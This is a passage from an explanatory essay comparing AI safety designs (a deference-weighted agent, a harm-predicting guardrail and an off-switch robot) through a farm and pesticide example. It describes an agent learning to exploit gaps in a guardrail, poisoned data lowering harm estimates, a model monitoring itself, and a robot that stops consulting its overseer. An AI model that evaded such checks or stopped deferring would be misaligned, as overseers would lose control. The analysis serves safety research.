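5. The task: it scores whatever the action is worth for its ordinary job.

The agent adds up these scores, weighting them so that the lower objectives can't outweigh deference. If the task is worth between −50 and +50, weights of 203, 103, 102, 101 and 1 would work, as long as every breach of the low-impact objective gets the full penalty. Acting without asking loses 2 × 203 = 406 points for deference. The most it could gain is 204 for truthfulness, 101 for low impact and 100 for the task, or 405 in total.

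This removes the need to estimate how reliable the farmer is. An ordinary off-switch robot bypasses a nervous farmer who stops too many good sprayings, but Nayebi's agent waits for him. It also waits for a careless farmer and then does what he allows. Nayebi proves that deference doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and needs two further assumptions to show that the agent does no harm on average. The person must stop any action he expects, given what he knows, to be worse than shutdown, and shutdown must have an average value of at least zero.

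The theorem for many rounds has a condition that is very hard to meet. The margins between the weights must be larger than 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and S is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the task's largest possible value. The margin that protects the low-impact objective is smaller than that objective's weight, and S is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The agent would then give the next round less than a ninth of the weight of the present one, and an agent that looks ahead this little couldn't manage a growing season. Making all the weights larger wouldn't raise the limit on γ.

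Nayebi says designers could learn the five scores from data, and describes what remains as ordinary machine learning. But people have to choose the side goals before anyone can measure impact. The single-round proof doesn't depend on any particular list, so it would still hold if none of the goals involved bees, and killing a hive would then count as no impact. If the designers added the number of living bees to the list, the agent would also lose points for saving a sick colony, because the penalty applies to any change. The truthfulness objective doesn't protect the bees either, since an agent that never mentions them hasn't said anything false.

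## Which design asks less of its designers, and which fails more safely?

Nayebi's agent needs a list of side goals, a guardrail needs a definition of harm, and an off-switch robot needs a model of the human. These requirements are hard to compare directly, so the table below breaks down what the guardrail and the robot need into the same six inputs. It assumes that the guardrail is built on LawZero's Predictor, with a definition of harm written by the village council in ordinary language, and that the robot learns a reward from the farmer's answers.

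| Input | Guardrail: who supplies it | Can an outsider inspect it? | Off-switch robot: who supplies it | Can an outsider inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes it can describe | Designers, who let it use any sentence about the world | Yes, by asking it about bees | Designers, who list the features of a field | Yes, if they publish the list |
| Evidence | Designers, who choose the documents and measurements | Only if they publish the data | The farmer, through his answers | The answers, but not what he knew when he gave them |
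| Link from evidence to harm | The council, which words the rule, and the network that interprets it | The wording; the interpretation only by testing | Designers, who choose the human model | The formula; whether it fits the farmer only by experiment |
| Prior | Designers, who favour short explanations | The principle, but hardly its effect on each reading of "harm" | Designers, who estimate what spraying is worth to him | Yes, if they state the numbers |
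| Cut-off | The council, which sets the threshold | Yes | Engineers, who decide what happens at shutdown | Yes, by pressing the switch |
| People who count | The council, through what the rule mentions | Yes, by reading the rule | Designers, who choose whose utility to include | Partly, because each person's weight also depends on the human model |

Both designs need something in every row. The council makes most of the value judgements for the guardrail, expressed as a sentence and a number that the beekeeper can read. The designers make most of them for the robot, partly through a formula about human error that few villagers would recognise as a decision about their water.

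In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues consider this kind of openness a major advantage of explicit specifications. They point out that developers in other safety-critical industries have to state the assumptions behind a safety claim, and regulators can challenge those assumptions. They add that people usually can't interpret a learned reward. Bengio and Russell both co-wrote the paper, so the criticism doesn't come from only one camp.

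### Eight kinds of safety specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The farm examples are additions.

| Level | Kind of specification | On the farm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The agent sprays whatever it likes |
| 1 | People judge by intuition | Some villagers look over the plan |
| 2 | A rule in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | "Do not harm anyone's water" |
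| 3 | A hand-written formal rule for a limited property | The well stays below the legal limit |
| 4 | A formal rule with some learned concepts | No hive dies, and a trained network recognises dead hives |
| 5 | A formal rule in parts, which an AI writes and people check | Separate rules for water, soil and bees, each checked by an expert |
| 6 | A comprehensive hand-written formal rule | A complete code of agricultural harm |
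| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, for the whole of life |

A guardrail that reads the council's rule in ordinary language is close to level 2, though it is less of a black box because the Predictor can also list the statements behind an estimate. The council can do better for the well with a level 3 rule, because the legal limit is a number, but it can't easily write such a rule for "harm".

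*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who can usually write a program for a rocket-steering method she has discovered, but not for the image processing she uses to recognise her mother. Similarly, people recognise many harms without being able to write down how they do it.

### The case for a narrow specification

In an 80,000 Hours interview from 2026, Bengio says that a mathematical formula for harm is "essentially impossible" wherever people and society are involved. A guardrail might still need much less than a robot that learns what people value, because it only has to separate harmful outcomes from the rest.

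Suppose spraying could turn out in 100 ways. Sorting them into harmful and harmless takes 100 yes-or-no answers, while ranking them from best to worst takes at least 525 because there are so many possible orders. A robot that weighs risks needs more than a full ranking, since it also has to know how much better one outcome is than another.

A yes-or-no rule also sets a point at which the system has done enough. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications that can be satisfied completely, which relieves the pressure to keep optimising. A robot rewarded for cleaner water could always increase its reward, perhaps by closing all the other farms in the valley. The council's rule gives it no reason to go further once contamination in the well is below the legal limit.

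Designers can sometimes avoid the hardest concepts. Nobody can write an exact rule for what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but engineers can specify that the car as a whole must not hit one. Dalrymple and colleagues also list tasks that they think need no complex specification, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, or AI hardware that provably works only in a given area.

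These arguments leave out the agent whose proposals the guardrail checks. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, suggests specifying performance separately from safety. On the farm, somebody would still have to tell the agent what to grow and how much effort it is worth. The guardrail's specification can be narrow partly because the agent has a broader one.

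### Where the short rule gets its shortness

Software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework hasn't solved the problem and that "you've just moved it around a bit". A proof of safety depends on a model of the world, and somebody has to show that the model is accurate enough. "The well stays below the limit" can be written in one line, but predicting whether it will requires a model of everything between the field and the well. The *Singapore Consensus* also calls world models with formal guarantees challenging to construct.

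Hatfield-Dodds's example is a proposal that DNA synthesisers should verify that whatever they make is safe for humans. He thinks this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson also doubts that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major threats from AI.

The post defending the approach responds with a narrower rule that no viral protein may let a virus enter a human cell. Checking this would mean modelling how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the cell's surface, within a tiny patch of membrane, instead of simulating a whole body. The post acknowledges that the rule would also block some useful gene therapies, and that the broader defence system it sketches is beyond current capabilities.

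The two sides are partly talking about different specifications. Checking that something is "safe for humans" requires an enormous model. Checking that it "can't enter a cell" requires a smaller one, but this rule blocks some medicines. Checking that it "isn't on this list of pathogens" is easy, but this rule lets new pathogens through. The council could likewise choose a simpler specification and ban every chemical that dissolves in water, which would need no model of the ground but would rule out most of the catalogue.

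A short rule is also easier to get around, as with the pesticide that spared the well but killed the hive. Dalrymple and colleagues relate this problem to *Goodhart's law*, under which a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a system optimises against it.

The case for narrowness is therefore good when people can name the harms and experts know how to predict them. The post defending the approach recommends it within roughly this limit, for electrical grids and supply chains. It describes chatbots as a poor fit because ordinary conversation is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

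### When refusing does harm

A guardrail can refuse whenever it is unsure, which seems to make mistakes in the rule less serious as long as refusing is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example where it isn't: switching off the controller of a moving self-driving car. They would give the system a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state, so designers also have to specify what a safe state is.

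One such arrangement, the *black-box simplex architecture*, pairs an advanced controller with a simple, cautious one. The check only has to show that the simple controller could still recover if it took over within the next few steps. This works for a greenhouse heater, which the simple controller can turn down in time, but not for a pesticide, which it can't remove once it has soaked into the ground.

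The threshold also fixes a rate of exchange between harm and benefit. Suppose an action is worth b if it does no harm and −h if it does. It is worth taking on average when

probability of harm < b / (b + h)

If a spraying is worth +10 when the well stays clean and −50 when it doesn't, it is worth doing on average only if the risk of contamination is below 10/60, or about 17%. A threshold of 1% would be right only if the harm were 99 times as large as the benefit. If another spraying would kill mosquitoes that spread malaria, and so is worth +200 when the well stays clean and −50 when it doesn't, the limit rises to 200/250, or 80%. At a 20% risk, a guardrail with a threshold of 15% blocks both sprayings. Blocking the first is correct, because it is worth −2 on average, but blocking the second is a mistake, because it is worth +150 on average.

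The council could count malaria as harm too, and have the guardrail compare spraying with not spraying, as LawZero's newer design does. But then the council would have to think in advance of malaria and everything else that could go wrong if the agent does nothing. A learned reward would include benefits such as preventing malaria without a separate clause, if the robot had learned what they were worth.

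### The case for learning from objections

An off-switch robot doesn't need a list of harms. If the farmer sees that spraying would kill the bees, he can press the switch, even if nobody has told the robot about bees. The guardrail has no similar way to use an objection that isn't already written into its rule.

The robot also doesn't need a full ranking of outcomes while it asks about every action. From each answer, it learns only whether the farmer prefers the action to a shutdown, which is the same kind of yes-or-no judgement a guardrail uses. It needs more information to choose what to propose, and much more once it acts without asking.

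At that point the robot faces the difficulties of inferring a reward from behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that many of these also affect the framework behind the off-switch game. So although the robot starts with less, its designers have to get more right before it can safely stop asking.

People also object only to what they notice, and often too late for the robot to learn the right thing. Suppose the pesticide takes six weeks to reach the well. The farmer smells it in the water one morning while the robot is planting beans, and he presses the switch. If the robot is designed to assume that people object to whatever is happening at the time, it will conclude that he doesn't want beans. In an example from Young, people discover years after a system's release that it has been biased.

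Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a highly accurate and interpretable model of human behaviour. They suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the system to be safe under every one. On the farm, that set would presumably include a farmer who allows every spraying. His switch would then add nothing to the guarantee, because the robot would have to be safe even if he never intervened.

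### Can a language model supply the concept of harm?

Both designs would need much less work if a machine already knew what people mean by harm. Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), argues that language models have made this part of the problem easier than some AI safety researchers expected. He discusses an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about a person who wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building. A genie that takes the wish literally might throw her out of the building. Barnett thinks that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, generally did what people intended instead of exactly what they said.

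Barnett argues that people could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good or bad and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. This is more specific than claiming that GPT-4 understood human values, since a system might understand them and still lie or say nothing. Later models could then serve as an explicit function for judging outcomes. He doesn't claim that this would make an AI care about the answers.

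A guardrail is well suited to using such a function because it only has to judge proposals and needs no goals of its own, though it still has to report its judgement honestly. An off-switch robot could benefit too, since its designers could use a language model to suggest features they had forgotten, such as bees, or to estimate how much farmers usually mind a hive dying.

Barnett anticipates the reply that avoiding a catastrophe takes better moral judgement than an average person's. He considers that standard unreasonable, and inconsistent with what Yudkowsky and his colleagues had previously asked for. But an average person's judgement rarely has to withstand a systematic search for its mistakes, and a model that judges each case equally well can still fail under such a search. Suppose a language model recognises 99% of harmful pesticides and its errors are independent. If an agent submits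 100 harmful pesticides, the chance that the model misses at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Bengio says in the interview that a fully adversarial contest is hopeless for the guardrail, because no neural network is perfect and an agent trained to get past it may find the gaps. He proposes training the two together, as one network, so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit cases where the guardrail is uncertain. The guardrail would also estimate how reliable its own answers are and refuse when that estimate is too low. This could help with a strange new chemical, but not with a harm that the network misjudges with high confidence.

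He also expects ambiguity to make the guardrail more cautious, since several plausible readings of a rule will move its estimate away from 0 or 1. This is true only up to a point, because in the earlier example with two readings of "harm", the guardrail still allowed the spraying when the more cautious reading had a weight of only 10%.

The 2026 labelling studies described earlier support a moderate version of Barnett's claim, since language models were consistent when given a detailed definition but sometimes disagreed without one. Such models are useful for applying a definition of harm and suggesting what it omits. The villagers still have to decide whose view of a trace in the water the model should apply, because there is no average villager for it to imitate.

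A model used as the judge may also share the agent's weaknesses. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, said that as far as he could tell, Anthropic had decided to have its Mythos model monitor itself. He saw a contradiction in trusting a model to check itself when its developer didn't otherwise trust it. Even an honest judge will probably overlook the same harms as the agent if both are copies of one model.

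### An unforeseen harm

Suppose the council's rule mentions only the well, and the robot's list of features doesn't include bees. The ground is clay, so the pesticide has a 1% chance of contaminating the well but a 50% chance of killing the hive in each field.

The guardrail approves the spraying of ten fields, and about five hives die. Nothing in its records looks wrong, because every action was below the threshold. Young describes a similar robot that follows all its rules but causes psychological harm. Its defenders can call it correct because psychological harm wasn't on the list. The guardrail will keep making the same mistake until somebody compares the rule with what happened. The council can then fix it quickly by adding hives to the rule, which doesn't require retraining the Predictor.

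It may still answer badly if its data contained little about this pesticide and bees. In their 2026 paper on the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues don't let a system's deployment results feed back into its current training, since this could reward it for steering events. So the dead hives can only enter the data for a later training run. Until then, somebody could include a report of them in the context of each question.

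With the off-switch robot, the farmer also allows the first spraying, because he doesn't know about the danger. After he finds a dead hive, he refuses the next spraying, which protects the bees that same day. But a robot that can't represent bees treats his justified refusals as mistakes. If they raise its estimate of his error rate from 30% to 40%, it stops asking him, as in the earlier example.

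The robot therefore recovers from an unforeseen harm faster than the guardrail only if its designers make it keep obeying refusals it can't explain. If they don't, the guardrail is safer in the long run, because nothing it learns can undo the council's correction.

### A corrupted record

A disconnected sensor that always shows zero can mislead even a guardrail with the right definition of harm, because the guardrail uses the readings to work out what the ground is made of. As in the first example, it starts with a 57% probability of gravel and a 36% chance that the next spraying will contaminate the well. The farmer sprays by hand, and each false zero counts as evidence for clay:

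| False readings | Probability of gravel | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 36% |
| 1 | 36% | 25% |
| 2 | 19% | 16% |
| 3 | 9% | 10% |

With a threshold of 15%, the guardrail allows the next spraying after the third false reading. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a system while it runs and switching to a backup if the data stop fitting the world model. That might not help here, because the clay theory predicts a row of clean readings. Their other proposals fit the case better. They suggest building sensors that are guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering, and letting a system's permission to operate run out after a fixed time, which would give somebody a reason to check the sensor each season.

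The off-switch robot might do better, because the farmer can notice a smell in the water or hear a neighbour complain. But if he relies on the same display as the robot, he sees three clean readings and lets it spray.

A fault in the record of his answers is more dangerous with the robot than with a guardrail. If a crossed wire records every "stop" as "allow", the robot concludes that he values the sprayings he tried to prevent, and starts looking for chances to do more of them. A false record of harm can make a guardrail let a bad proposal through, but doesn't make it seek one out. The agent whose proposals the guardrail checks may still seek out bad ones if its own objective is wrong.

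Somebody might also corrupt the data deliberately. Bengio and colleagues' theorems require that nobody has selected the data with hostile intent, and they don't cover a prior or dataset engineered to lead to harm. A pesticide company that could fill the data with favourable reports could lower the guardrail's estimate of harm without tampering with the guardrail itself.

### A mistaken overseer

The guardrail is clearly the safer design when the harm is already in its rule. The farmer may believe that the pesticide is harmless. The off-switch robot asks him whether to spray, he says yes, and the robot contaminates the well. The guardrail blocks the spraying whatever he says.

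The council can also be mistaken. Suppose it copies the legal limit in milligrams instead of micrograms, so the rule allows a thousand times too much. The farmer's mistake affected one field, but this one affects every farm that uses the rule until somebody corrects it. But any chemist who reads the rule could find the error before the first spraying, whereas nobody could have found the farmer's false belief by inspecting the robot.

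A farm could use both designs and spray only if the guardrail allows it and the farmer agrees. If the guardrail misses 10% of bad sprayings, the farmer misses 20%, and their errors are independent, only 2% get past both. But using both also blocks more good sprayings. If each wrongly stops 20% of them, together they stop 36%.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the same multiplication for redundant components in a car, provided they fail independently. On the farm, the failures could easily be linked. If a dead sensor makes the guardrail miss bad sprayings, and the farmer checks the same sensor before he answers, he will probably miss them too, and the share that gets past both will be closer to 10% than to 2%.
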